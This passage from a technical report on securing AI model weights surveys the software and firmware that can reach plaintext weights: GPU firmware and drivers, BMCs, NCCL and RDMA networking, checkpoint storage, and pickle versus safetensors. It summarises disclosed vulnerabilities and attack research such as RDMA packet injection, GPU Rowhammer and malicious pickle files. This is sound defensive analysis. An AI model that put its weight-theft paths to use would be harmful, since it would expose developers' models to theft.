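This rearrangement leaves much less code in the operating system's kernel, where a flaw can expose the whole machine, and anyone can read, compile and test that code. The functions in the GSP are harder to check because their source is closed, the file that threedots.ovh examined contained no function names, and an operator's security software, which runs on the host, can't monitor the GSP. Researchers can disassemble the firmware, but they can't fix a flaw they find, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

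Firmware signing is still worth having. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) describes an attack called MOLE on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The kernel's driver loads the firmware for the GPU's control processor without checking a signature, so an attacker who controls the kernel can substitute their own. The substitute firmware can then copy out protected data at more than 40 MB per second. At 40 MB per second, copying a terabyte would take about seven hours. Hasan proposes having a more privileged part of the main processor check the firmware and lock it in place, but tested this only in emulation. NVIDIA's H100 checks the signature itself, which blocks this substitution unless an attacker finds a flaw in the check or steals the signing key.

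NVIDIA has also tried to reduce flaws in its firmware. Since about 2018 it has used SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove a program free of memory errors, for some security-critical code. Published examples include the code that authenticates other firmware when the GPU starts. Most of the detail comes from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools and has an interest in a favorable account. Proofs about this startup code don't cover the rest of the firmware. The GSP took over work from a driver written in C, so much of its code is probably still C, but NVIDIA has published no breakdown by language.

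Linux developers are writing Nova, a kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs, in Rust. The C code it would replace can read the weights and is more prone to memory errors. Nova also depends on the closed GSP firmware, so that firmware would remain.

### The rest of the firmware

The GSP is one of several processors on the board that run firmware NVIDIA supplies as signed binaries. Others handle security checks, power and the links between GPUs. How much access each processor has to GPU memory depends on hardware that NVIDIA doesn't fully document, so the cautious assumption is that all of this firmware can access the weights.

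The server's boot firmware starts the machine, then chooses and launches the operating system, so an attacker who alters it can alter everything that follows. On Intel and AMD servers, part of it stays in memory and keeps running with more privilege than the kernel. A few specialist firms, such as AMI and Insyde, supply much of the world's boot firmware, often building on the open-source EDK II. Server makers then add their own closed code.

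AMI also sells MegaRAC, widely used software for the BMC, and companies such as Dell and HPE have their own. OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, contains a complete small Linux system. The BMC, which can restart the server, therefore has its own kernel, network services and security updates.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that accelerator cards, network cards and switches all enlarge the trusted computing base, and that only a few companies make them. Customers who want firmware source code or an audit therefore have few other suppliers to turn to. The report also says that one compromise can spread across a cluster through baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and the systems that manage them. It recommends giving the management network the strictest protection in the data center and vetting firmware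 suppliers.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's GPU driver is part of the Linux kernel, and its repository is far larger than NVIDIA's. sk puts the driver at about 6.35 million lines in version 7.2, including the part for computing, which makes it the largest driver in the kernel. Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* reported that it had grown from four million lines in less than four years and made up 15 percent of the kernel.

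Most of those lines do nothing when the driver runs. Ferramentas Linux's *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026) splits the six million lines in Linux 7.0 into about 4.4 million lines of header files and 1.6 million lines of C. AMD's internal tools generate most of these headers from the hardware's specification. A typical header line names the address of one of the chip's control registers, so programmers can write the name instead of a number. A name that the driver never uses adds no instructions to the compiled program. The C files better indicate how much code a reviewer would have to read, though they also include code for display hardware and older cards.

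By total line count, AMD's driver is nearly seven times as large as NVIDIA's open modules. Without AMD's headers, the ratio falls below two, though NVIDIA's 935,000 lines include headers too. NVIDIA's count also omits the functions in the GSP, for which no source is available. AMD publishes most of its application-side software as well, in a collection called ROCm, so an outsider can follow a shard through the source code from the inference server to the kernel and up to the GPU. They can't follow it through AMD's GPU firmware, which is still a closed binary.

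Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, as do a growing number of model developers and inference providers. Google publishes JAX, a framework for writing models, and XLA, a compiler that prepares them for the hardware, but distributes libtpu, the library that operates its TPUs, as a binary. Amazon publishes the source of the kernel driver for its Trainium chips, but distributes the runtime library that applications load as a binary. Neither company publishes the source of its chips' firmware. A customer who rents these accelerators gets the chip, the driver, the hypervisor and the data center from a single supplier. The customer doesn't have to trust NVIDIA or its firmware, but has nobody independent of the cloud provider to check the rest.

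### Sizes, suppliers and access

| Layer | Supplier | Source | Access to the weights | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Community, built by a distributor | Open | Reaching; holding if it caches plaintext files | 30.5 million lines, cloc, June 2026 (sk) |
| KVM and QEMU | Community | Open | Reaching | About 1.5 million lines, 2020 (Amazon's engineers) |
| kubelet, containerd and runc | Community | Open | Reaching | No published count |
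| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | NVIDIA | Open | Reaching | No published count |
| NVIDIA kernel modules | NVIDIA | Open | Reaching; holding when they move weights | About 935,000 lines, October 2025, tool not stated |
| CUDA driver library | NVIDIA | Closed | Holding | No published count |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Closed | Reaching | 39 MB, 2022 (threedots.ovh) |
| Other NVIDIA GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Closed | Reaching | No published count |
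| AMD kernel driver | AMD | Open | Reaching; holding when it moves weights | 6.35 million lines, June 2026 (sk), mostly generated headers |
| Boot firmware | AMI, Insyde, server makers | Mostly closed | Reaching | No published count |
| BMC firmware | AMI, server makers, OpenBMC | Mostly closed | Reaching | No published count |

### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Vendors have fixed serious flaws at most of these levels since the start of 2025. The table's severity scores run from 0 to 10, and the effects listed are those that the vendor or its advisers considered possible.

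| Component | Disclosed | Severity | Possible effect | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Linux driver (CVE-2026-24187) | May 2026 | 8.8 | Running code, gaining privileges, reading data | Driver update |
| NVIDIA driver, kernel part (CVE-2026-24190) | May 2026 | 7.8 | Running code, gaining privileges, reading data | Driver update |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | July 2025 | 9.0 | Running code on the host with raised privileges | Version 1.17.8 |
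| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23359) | February 2025 | 8.3 | Access to the host's files from a container | Version 1.17.4 |
| runc (three flaws) | November 2025 | High | Escape from a container to the host | Versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 |
| AMI MegaRAC BMC (CVE-2024-54085) | March 2025 | 10.0 | Control of the BMC without a password | Firmware update from the server maker |

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* of May 19, 2026, is the source for the two driver flaws. NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in all, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, the official record of the worst one, describes a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The severity scores come from an advisory by the UAE's Cyber Security Council, which ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial center, passed on.

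An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-24187 only from inside the machine, but someone outside could get in by taking over the inference server with a malformed request. The attacker could then run code on the node and use a driver flaw to get from the container into the kernel. That would add nothing to the access they already had to the server's own weights, but it could let them reach other models on the machine and switch off the host's monitoring. The risk is more obvious on machines that several customers share. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to a US network of research computing clusters, identified the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant in a batch that also covered NVIDIA's inference software.

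The affected products in the same bulletin include the software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*. A separate flaw in that software could let a user write outside their assigned memory and so read or alter data, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds write in NVIDIA Windows GPU Display Driver*. Cybersecurity Help knew of no public attack code for it.

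GPU drivers need frequent security updates. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) dates NVIDIA's two previous driver security bulletins to January 2026 and October 2025. Replacing the driver means stopping the inference server and reloading the model, which sends a terabyte of plaintext weights back through host memory on every node. In confidential mode, the owner also has to approve the new versions first. Delaying updates until a maintenance window leaves known flaws open until then.

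The container flaws were easier to fix because an operator can replace the toolkit without changing the driver. But CVE-2025-23359 let attackers bypass NVIDIA's fix for an earlier flaw from September 2024. The BMC flaw was the most severe. It was also the slowest to fix because AMI sells to server makers, and each had to build and distribute its own update. In June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be using.

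Software updates can't fully repair a weakness in the memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighboring rows that it has no permission to access. Researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card in July 2025, and NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs most single changed bits. *GPUBreach* extends the method to gain privileges on the GPU. Page tables are vulnerable because they sit in GPU memory like any other data. One changed bit in an entry can make a program's own address point to another program's memory, even if the driver has no bugs.

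## Collective communication libraries and RDMA networking

A model that spans several GPUs needs software to move data from one GPU's memory to another's. Collective communication libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL do this, with help from network cards and switches that run their own software. Whether any of them handles plaintext weights depends on the job. Some training methods send most of the model between GPUs at every step, while a server that only answers requests may send none of it once the model has loaded.

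### Which transfers carry the weights

In a toy example with four weights and four GPUs, a broadcast copies all four weights from one GPU to the others. In an all-gather, each GPU starts with a different weight, and they exchange weights until every GPU has all four. An all-reduce combines numbers instead of just copying them. During training, each GPU works through different examples and calculates its own corrections to the weights. The all-reduce adds up the corrections for each weight and gives every GPU the totals.

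| Operation | GPU 0 starts with | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | Every GPU ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast | 3, 5, 2, 8 | nothing | nothing | nothing | 3, 5, 2, 8 |
| All-gather | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3, 5, 2, 8 |
| All-reduce | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 5, 5 |

One common method passes the numbers around a ring. For the first correction, GPU 0 sends its 1 to GPU 1, which adds its own 0 and sends 1 to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds 2 and sends 3 to GPU 3, which adds 1 to get the total, 4. The total then passes around the ring to GPUs 0, 1 and 2. The other three corrections go around at the same time from different starting points, so every link is in use. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counts seven steps for four GPUs, because each GPU only sends in the first step and only receives in the last.

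Fully sharded training uses the all-gather on the weights themselves. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of every layer. The GPUs all-gather a layer's weights before computing it, then discard the slices they received. In the simplest version, every GPU receives nearly the whole model at every training step. Developers of very large models usually also divide the work in other ways, which keep the exchange within smaller groups of GPUs.

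The corrections are less useful to a thief, who could not rebuild the model from them alone. But a thief who already had an older checkpoint, including the optimizer's state, could apply them to bring it up to date.

Inference traffic is different. The operator can serve the trillion-parameter model on eight accelerators by splitting each layer across all eight, which is called tensor parallelism. Each accelerator multiplies the input by its own part of the weights, and an all-reduce adds up the partial results. The links carry only these results, called activations, which still need protection for privacy because they depend on users' text.

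Reinforcement learning mixes the two patterns. Inference servers attempt tasks, and a trainer scores the attempts, adjusts the weights, and sends the new version back to the servers. Each update of the example model moves 1 TB of plaintext, which takes about 20 seconds over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link. Some serving systems also start a new server by copying the weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running the model. This sends the weights over the network in plaintext unless the operator encrypts the link, whereas the shard loaded from the object store crossed the network only as ciphertext.

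| Job | What crosses the links | Plaintext weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully sharded training, before each layer | Slices of the layer's weights | Yes, at every step |
| Training, after measuring the error | Corrections to the weights | No, but they can update an old copy |
| Tensor-parallel inference | Activations | No |
| Serving a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks | Activations | No |
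| Reading prompts on one server and writing answers on another | Cached results for each conversation | No |
| Reinforcement learning, after each update | A new version of the model | Yes |
| Starting an inference server from a peer | The whole model | Yes |

### Inside NCCL

NCCL is open source and has thorough documentation for the programmers who call it. But Hu and colleagues at ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Broadcom describe its internal design as "largely opaque" and point to the many questions that users post about how it works. Their description covers version 2.19.1. Few people outside NVIDIA, then, know the code well enough to judge a change to it.

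A job usually starts one process for each GPU. The processes share an identifier, which NCCL uses to join them into a group called a communicator. During setup, NCCL detects how the GPUs, CPUs and network cards are connected and arranges the GPUs into rings and trees.

When an application requests an all-gather, NCCL estimates which algorithm and transfer protocol will be fastest for the message size. It sends large messages in big chunks. For very small ones, it may attach a flag to every four bytes so that the receiver can start work immediately. When this data goes to another server, the CPU has to check for the flags. It can do this faster in its own memory, so the data passes through host memory even if the network card could have read it directly from the GPU.

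NCCL then launches its own GPU programs. It divides the data among channels, each with a buffer of up to about 5 MB, and runs dozens of transfers at once across many thousands of threads. This concurrency makes NCCL fast but hard to verify with the formal methods that worked on seL4, since a proof would have to hold for every order in which the transfers could overlap.

Within a server, NCCL prefers NVLink and falls back on PCIe. If two GPUs are attached to different processor sockets, it may use shared memory, where one process writes the data to host memory and the other reads it. On some machines, NCCL instead sends the data out through one network card and back in through another, because that is faster than crossing between the processors. Plaintext weights can therefore pass through a network card even when they are moving between GPUs in the same server.

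For transfers between servers, the GPU program puts data into a buffer, and a CPU thread called the proxy tells the network card to send it. NCCL can use RDMA or ordinary network connections, and it can also load third-party plug-ins, such as the one Amazon provides for its own network cards. A plug-in runs inside the inference server or trainer process and can read everything that process can. An operator who lists NCCL in the inventory should list its plug-ins too. A build-time SBOM could miss them because NCCL loads them as the program starts.

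NVIDIA's SHARP technology lets network switches add up gradients in transit, and NVLink switches can do the same within a server. This reduces traffic, but the switches need the gradients in plaintext to add them. NVLink switches can also help with all-gathers, which carry the weights in fully sharded training.

RCCL, AMD's counterpart to NCCL, began as an adaptation of it. UCX and libfabric work at a lower level, giving other software one interface to many kinds of network, and several companies contribute to each. All four libraries are open source, but their developers do not publish line counts. Counting every line in a repository would also overstate how much code one server uses. NCCL 2.19.1 has separate files for direct GPU-to-GPU links, shared memory, NVLink switches, InfiniBand-style RDMA, ordinary sockets and computation inside the network. A model that fits on one server does not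 need the last three after it has loaded.

### How a network card reads GPU memory

In an ordinary network transfer, the operating systems at both ends handle the data and can check or encrypt it. RDMA bypasses the operating systems. The application first registers a region of memory with its network card, which tells the card where the region is and fixes it in place. The card returns a local key for the application and a remote key for a partner. The two applications then exchange memory addresses, connection numbers and remote keys over a normal network connection (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026, *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*). After that, either card can read or write the other machine's registered memory.

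According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), GPUDirect RDMA lets compatible network cards access GPU memory directly, avoiding intermediate copies in host memory. In NCCL, the proxy registers a buffer in GPU memory with the network card, using either an NVIDIA kernel module or Linux's system for sharing buffers between devices. Before each transfer, the receiver sends a short message with its buffer's address and remote key, and the sender's card writes directly into that buffer.

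In the version Hu and colleagues studied, the buffer holds only the data in transit, so a partner with the key can't use it to read the other 125 GB or so on the GPU. The network card enforces this limit by checking the key. If an attacker has altered the card's firmware, the check offers no protection, and the remaining barrier is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which addresses each device can use. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that weak IOMMU enforcement can let a card reach outside its assigned memory. On machines tuned for speed, transfers between a card and a GPU on the same PCIe switch may bypass the IOMMU entirely.

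The network card's firmware can thus reach the weights even on a node that never sends them over the network. The card's driver runs in the operating system kernel and has the same access as the rest of the kernel. Switches cannot access a server's memory, but their software can read any plaintext that passes through them. On many switch models, that software includes a complete Linux system.

| Part | Supplier | Source | Fully sharded training | Serving from one server |
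| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | Open | Holding | Reaching |
| RCCL | AMD | Open | Holding | Reaching |
| UCX and libfabric | Several companies | Open | Holding if they carry the traffic | Reaching if loaded |
| Network card driver | Card makers, often through Linux | Mostly open | Reaching | Reaching |
| Network card firmware | NVIDIA, Broadcom and others | Closed | Holding unless another part encrypts first | Reaching |
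| Network switches | NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco and others | Mostly closed | Holding unless the cards encrypt end to end | Ciphertext-only if the shards are encrypted |
| NVLink switches | NVIDIA | Closed | Holding unless the GPUs encrypt | Carry activations, not weights |

### What researchers broke in 2021

RDMA came from supercomputers, whose designers assumed that every machine on the network could be trusted. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found InfiniBand's protections insufficient against both attackers on the network and attackers on the connected machines. The researchers impersonated legitimate senders to insert packets into other people's connections, accessed memory without authorization and cut off service. In a 2021 talk, Taranov reported ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight suggested mitigations.

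The remote key is the central problem because a program that has it and the memory address can read or write the region with no further proof of identity. Each RDMA write request carries both in its header, and the basic protocol doesn't encrypt them. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), which runs RDMA on ordinary data center networks, wraps the same request in standard internet packets. Engineers like being able to inspect this traffic with their usual tools, but an intruder can inspect it the same way.

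| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable headers and contents | Copy weights in transit, learn remote keys | Encryption on the card |
| No strong check on the sender | Insert packets into someone else's connection | Authentication of each packet |
| Registered regions larger than the job needs | Read memory unrelated to the transfer | Small regions and separate protection domains |
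| Remote keys that stay valid for a long time | Keep reading after the job has ended | Short-lived keys |
| Loose IOMMU settings | Use a card to reach memory outside its assignment | Strict IOMMU enforcement |

Researchers proposed fixes before and after ReDMArk. In 2020 Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues designed sRDMA, in which network cards authenticate and encrypt the traffic. Bedrock, a 2022 design by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, put source checks, access control and logging into programmable switches instead, so operators wouldn't have to change their cards or RDMA software.

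The basic protocol has changed little since then. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still describes RoCE as exposing both headers and payloads, and cites work showing how easily an attacker can hijack a connection despite the remote keys and packet numbering. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that RDMA lacks built-in encryption and authentication. However, expensive network cards now encrypt RDMA traffic themselves, and *The Computer System Trail* (2026) says many cards include a protocol such as Google's PSP, which doesn't need the main processor. An operator with such cards can close much of the gap that ReDMArk exposed by turning on encryption and managing the keys.

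### Encrypting NVLink

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in confidential mode, but the H100 does not. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that communication between H100s must go through the host to be protected.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. Encryption reduced the raw bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They summarize the loss on NCCL's collective operations as about 10 percent, but the speeds they list show losses of 16 percent for all-reduce (185 to 156 GB per second) and 13 percent for all-to-all.

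How much this slows a job depends on the share of its time it spends communicating. A mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights lost about 3 percent of its throughput when split across eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. With short answers of 256 tokens, the eight-GPU version lost about 14 percent, because the model spent more of its time reading prompts, which needs heavy traffic between GPUs. Serving software without the right patches lost 30 to 40 percent even on a single GPU, which doesn't use NVLink, because exchanges between the GPU and the host were slower.

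Training slowed more, with two test models taking 11 and 13 percent longer per step. A third run, which used one-byte numbers to save time, took 24 percent longer, but the paper's headline range of 10 to 13 percent excludes it. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing appearing to cause little slowdown, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Still, these are probably the best figures available for traffic inside one server, because the two runs in each comparison differed only in the confidential settings.

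For the most secure facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for encrypted links between accelerators, as part of a design in which data enters and leaves each accelerator encrypted and is plaintext only inside it. They also call for protecting accelerators against physical tampering, because encrypting the links doesn't protect the chips themselves.

### Encrypting Ethernet and InfiniBand

Ordinary web encryption can't protect RDMA traffic because RDMA bypasses the software that does the encrypting. On Ethernet, operators can encrypt each link or the whole route. MACsec, a long-established standard, normally encrypts each link separately, so each switch decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again for the next link. This keeps someone tapping the fiber from reading the traffic but leaves the switches in the trusted computing base. PSP and similar protocols encrypt from one network card to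 the other, so the switches between them receive only ciphertext and the addresses they need for routing.

Moving encryption onto the network card can add trusted code. Inavolu and Hasan use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system. In their design, the DPU copies the application's data into its own memory, Linux software on the DPU builds the RDMA packets, and an encryption engine then applies MACsec. They say the design runs at the full speed of the link, but their slides include no measurements. The DPU holds plaintext before encryption, and Inavolu and Hasan also promote it as a place to run load balancers and AI gateways. Doing so would put code that handles outside requests on a device that may also be carrying weights.

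Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting in a switch, which would spare operators from buying new cards. The same equipment carried unencrypted RDMA at 37.2 gigabits per second, but their prototype reached only 1.9. At that speed, copying the 1 TB model once would take about 70 minutes, which shows how much hardware support matters. The prototype used a simple form of AES in which identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, and it didn't protect against tampering. Intel has been phasing out the switch chip since 2025.

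InfiniBand traffic is harder to encrypt than internet packets. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit*, by Diamond, Graham and Clark, explains that InfiniBand is fast because it avoids the main processor, while conventional encryption of internet packets sends the data through it. The paper examines NVIDIA's BlueField-2 card as a way to do the encryption in hardware. Native InfiniBand traffic doesn't consist of internet packets, so tools built for those, such as IPsec, don't automatically cover it. A cluster that relies on InfiniBand may therefore still depend on physical control of its cables and switches.

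Physical control is weakest when training spans several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft's use of dedicated fiber to connect its data centers, and warn that attackers can target such connections to intercept traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want every link between facilities to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a single flaw or backdoor isn't enough to expose the traffic. They leave open whether this would stop the most capable states over long distances, which is one reason they would use couriers for large transfers of weights.

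### RDMA in confidential mode

Turning on a GPU's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely, according to Asad and Grunseid. The network card is outside the protected boundary, so data for another server has to go from the GPU to the guest's memory, across the network to the other guest, and then to its GPU. Software in each guest must also encrypt the data before passing it to the card, or the host could read it.

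The bottleneck is the transfer between GPU and guest, because about one processor core per GPU does the encryption and extra threads don't help. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without confidential mode. At the two confidential-mode speeds, a 125 GB share of the example model would take about 13 to 36 seconds, excluding network time. That is acceptable for loading a model, and perhaps for an occasional update in reinforcement learning. Fully sharded training across servers would repeat transfers like this at every step. The study did not measure that case, but such a delay would hardly be practical in a run lasting months.

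Serving from one machine avoids the problem. Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory in confidential mode, so eight of them can hold the 1 TB model with room for conversations, and encrypted NVLink connections carry the traffic between them. Models too large for one machine, and services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, still need the blocked path.

TDISP, the standard behind the direct encrypted link planned for newer processors and GPUs, could remove the detour. If both the network card and the GPU supported it, GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected boundary. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware and driver support isn't yet shipping for the system they tested. Using TDISP this way would also bring the network card's firmware, which confidential mode currently excludes, back into the trusted computing base.

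## Checkpoint storage and model file formats

A training cluster has to keep copying the weights out of GPU memory, because a crash would otherwise wipe out weeks of work. Hardware in such dense data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and a single failed server can halt a whole run. *BitSnap* (2025) cites two machine crashes a day during the training of Meta's OPT model and eight a day for Llama 3.1. Training jobs usually save a checkpoint every few hundred steps. After a crash, the job reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats only the steps since then.

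Engineers also use checkpoints to pause a job when a more urgent one needs the machines, to study how a model changes during training, and to go back to a point before training became unstable. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) notes that some teams save a checkpoint after every training step to see the effect of individual batches of examples.

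### Twelve terabytes at a time

A training checkpoint is much larger than the finished model. Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move the weight. At four bytes each for the weight and the two averages, every parameter takes 12 bytes, so a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 12 TB, of which only 4 TB is weights. A thief who wants only to run the model could round the weights to one byte each and take 1 TB, while one who wants to continue the training would need the averages too.

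If a training step takes 30 seconds and the cluster saves every 300 steps, it writes 12 TB every two and a half hours, an average of about 10.7 gigabits per second. That is more than 10,000 times the 1 Mbit/s cap in the earlier theft example, so a developer who relies on such a cap has to put the checkpoint storage and all of its software inside the boundary.

The copies add up quickly. The table assumes a 90-day run in which the developer keeps the three latest checkpoints and one from each day.

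| Copies | Complete sets of weights | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saved checkpoints, stored once | 93 | 1,116 TB |
| The same checkpoints, stored three times in case drives fail | 279 | 3,348 TB |
| One-byte copies for five evaluation servers each day, if nobody deletes them | 450 | 450 TB |

Early checkpoints are worth little to a thief, but one from the last week of training is probably almost as good as the finished model. Many storage systems split each file across many servers, with enough spare pieces to rebuild lost ones, instead of keeping three full replicas. A thief who steals one drive therefore gets only fragments, but a thief whose account can read the whole directory still gets everything in it. Copies made for evaluation are easy to overlook because they sit on other machines, often under looser rules than the training cluster's.

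Researchers are trying to shrink checkpoints for speed. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and Guo, 2026) saves a layer only when its weights have changed by more than a threshold, which cut the total size by a factor of up to 22.6 in post-training, the shorter stage after the main run. The stored files must still add up to a whole model so that the job can restart from them. In *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the training servers keep recent changes in their own and each other's memory, and send full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. This speeds up recovery from small failures, but more machines hold recent weights.

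### From GPU memory to the storage servers

In a cluster of 1,000 servers, each server writes about 12 GB of the 12 TB. According to its documentation, PyTorch's distributed checkpointing has each process save only the part of the model it holds. Other training software works similarly, and Gossman and colleagues describe checkpoints of hundreds to thousands of files.

PyTorch's basic save function pauses training while it reserves host memory, copies tensors there from the GPU, converts them to a byte stream and writes it to disk. Other tools shorten the pause by copying the data to host memory and writing it to disk while training continues, so a second plaintext copy stays in host memory until the write finishes. The asynchronous writer in NVIDIA's training library Megatron Core extends PyTorch's writer and writes from several processes, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.filesystem_async*.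 Each of those processes therefore holds plaintext weights.

The data then passes to a storage client on the same server. For an object store, the client is a library that sends PUT requests. For a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can write at once, the client is usually part of the operating system kernel. This client gets the file's location from a metadata server and sends the contents to the storage servers. Unless the program uses direct writes, the operating systems at both ends also keep temporary copies in their file caches.

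Encryption can begin as soon as the data reaches host memory, or in principle earlier, in a GPU program. The later it begins, the more of the storage software handles plaintext.

| Where encryption happens | Software that holds plaintext | Storage software that handles only ciphertext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the training process, before the write | Checkpoint code and its writer processes | Storage client, storage servers, drives |
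| In the storage client | The same, plus the client and often the kernel's file cache | Storage servers, drives |
| On the storage servers | The same, plus the server software, and network cards and switches if the link isn't encrypted | Drives |
| On the drives | All of the above, plus the drives' firmware | None |

In every row, the training server's kernel can still read the weights in memory.

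Encryption in the training process can be fast. At the 2.2 GB per second that Honeycomb reached on one processor core, a server would encrypt its 12 GB in under six seconds, and could do so in the background. PyTorch's file writer already imports an extension for transforming data as it writes to a file, and that extension is a natural place to add encryption. Managing the keys is harder. The job needs the decryption key at every restart, so a run that crashes eight times a day needs a key service that can release the key each time without a person's approval.

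RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit. A storage service that encrypts weights for the developer would satisfy this recommendation but still handle the weights in plaintext. RAND also calls for cryptographic protection while the weights are generated and stored, which encryption inside the training process comes closer to providing.

Direct transfer between GPU and storage, by contrast, can enlarge the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage extends the idea of GPUDirect RDMA to storage devices, so the data skips host memory, where software usually encrypts it. Unless a GPU program encrypts the data first, it leaves the GPU in plaintext, and the network card or drive must be trusted with it. Other speed improvements also add privileged code. Gossman and colleagues wrote checkpoints up to 7.6 times as fast as TorchSnapshot, a PyTorch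 tool, by grouping data into larger writes and using a library that shares buffers between the program and the kernel.

| Component | Supplier | Source | Access to the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch distributed checkpointing | PyTorch Foundation | Open | Holding |
| Megatron Core's checkpoint writer | NVIDIA | Open | Holding |
| Lustre client, a common parallel file system's kernel part | Open-source community, led by the storage company DDN | Open | Reaching; holding unless the training process encrypts |
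| Lustre servers | The same | Open | Holding unless the training node encrypts |
| Object store client | Cloud providers and others | Mostly open | Reaching; holding unless the training process encrypts |
| Object store servers | Cloud providers and others | Mostly closed | Holding unless the training node encrypts |
| GPUDirect Storage | NVIDIA | Partly open | Holding unless a GPU program encrypts |

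None of these components has a published line count. That matters less for the storage servers than for the checkpoint code, which has to stay in the trusted computing base. A developer can remove the storage servers from it by encrypting the weights before they reach the servers.

### When loading a file runs a program

Some model files can run code on the machine that opens them. PyTorch's traditional format relies on pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the loader carries them out in order. Some of the instructions import a function by name and call it. To restore a date, a file can call Python's date function with the values 2026, 10 and 7. But a file can also call a function that runs operating system commands. Whoever wrote the file then controls the program that loaded it, and on a training or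 inference node that program can read the weights.

PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, warns that "PyTorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. A developer mostly loads its own checkpoints, so an attacker would first have to alter one in storage. Authenticated encryption lets the loader reject an altered file before any pickle instruction runs. Researchers also download models from strangers to compare with their own. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that F5 Labs, a security research group, found that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files, and warned against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety.

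Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, stores no executable code. Each file has a short header followed by the tensors, which are arrays of numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position in the file, so the loader can check that the stated positions match the tensor's size. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 tensor of two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes.

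Nobody has published a line count for the safetensors loader or the pickle loader. The safetensors library's main file had at least 454 lines in March 2023, judging by the line numbers cited in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023). Pickle's own loader isn't large either, but a pickle file can call functions in any Python package installed on the machine, so a reviewer would have to consider all of those packages too. The safetensors loader depends on only a few other libraries.

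Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI and Stability AI, ordered an assessment of safetensors, and two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on it. They made ten findings, none of high severity. The core library, written in Rust, contained no "unsafe" code, which bypasses the compiler's memory checks. But Dahlgren and colleagues rated its handling of untrusted data weak because it didn't check all the sizes in the header. An attacker could append a second file so that one program read the result as a safetensors model and another read it as a different model. To demonstrate this, the consultants made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive.

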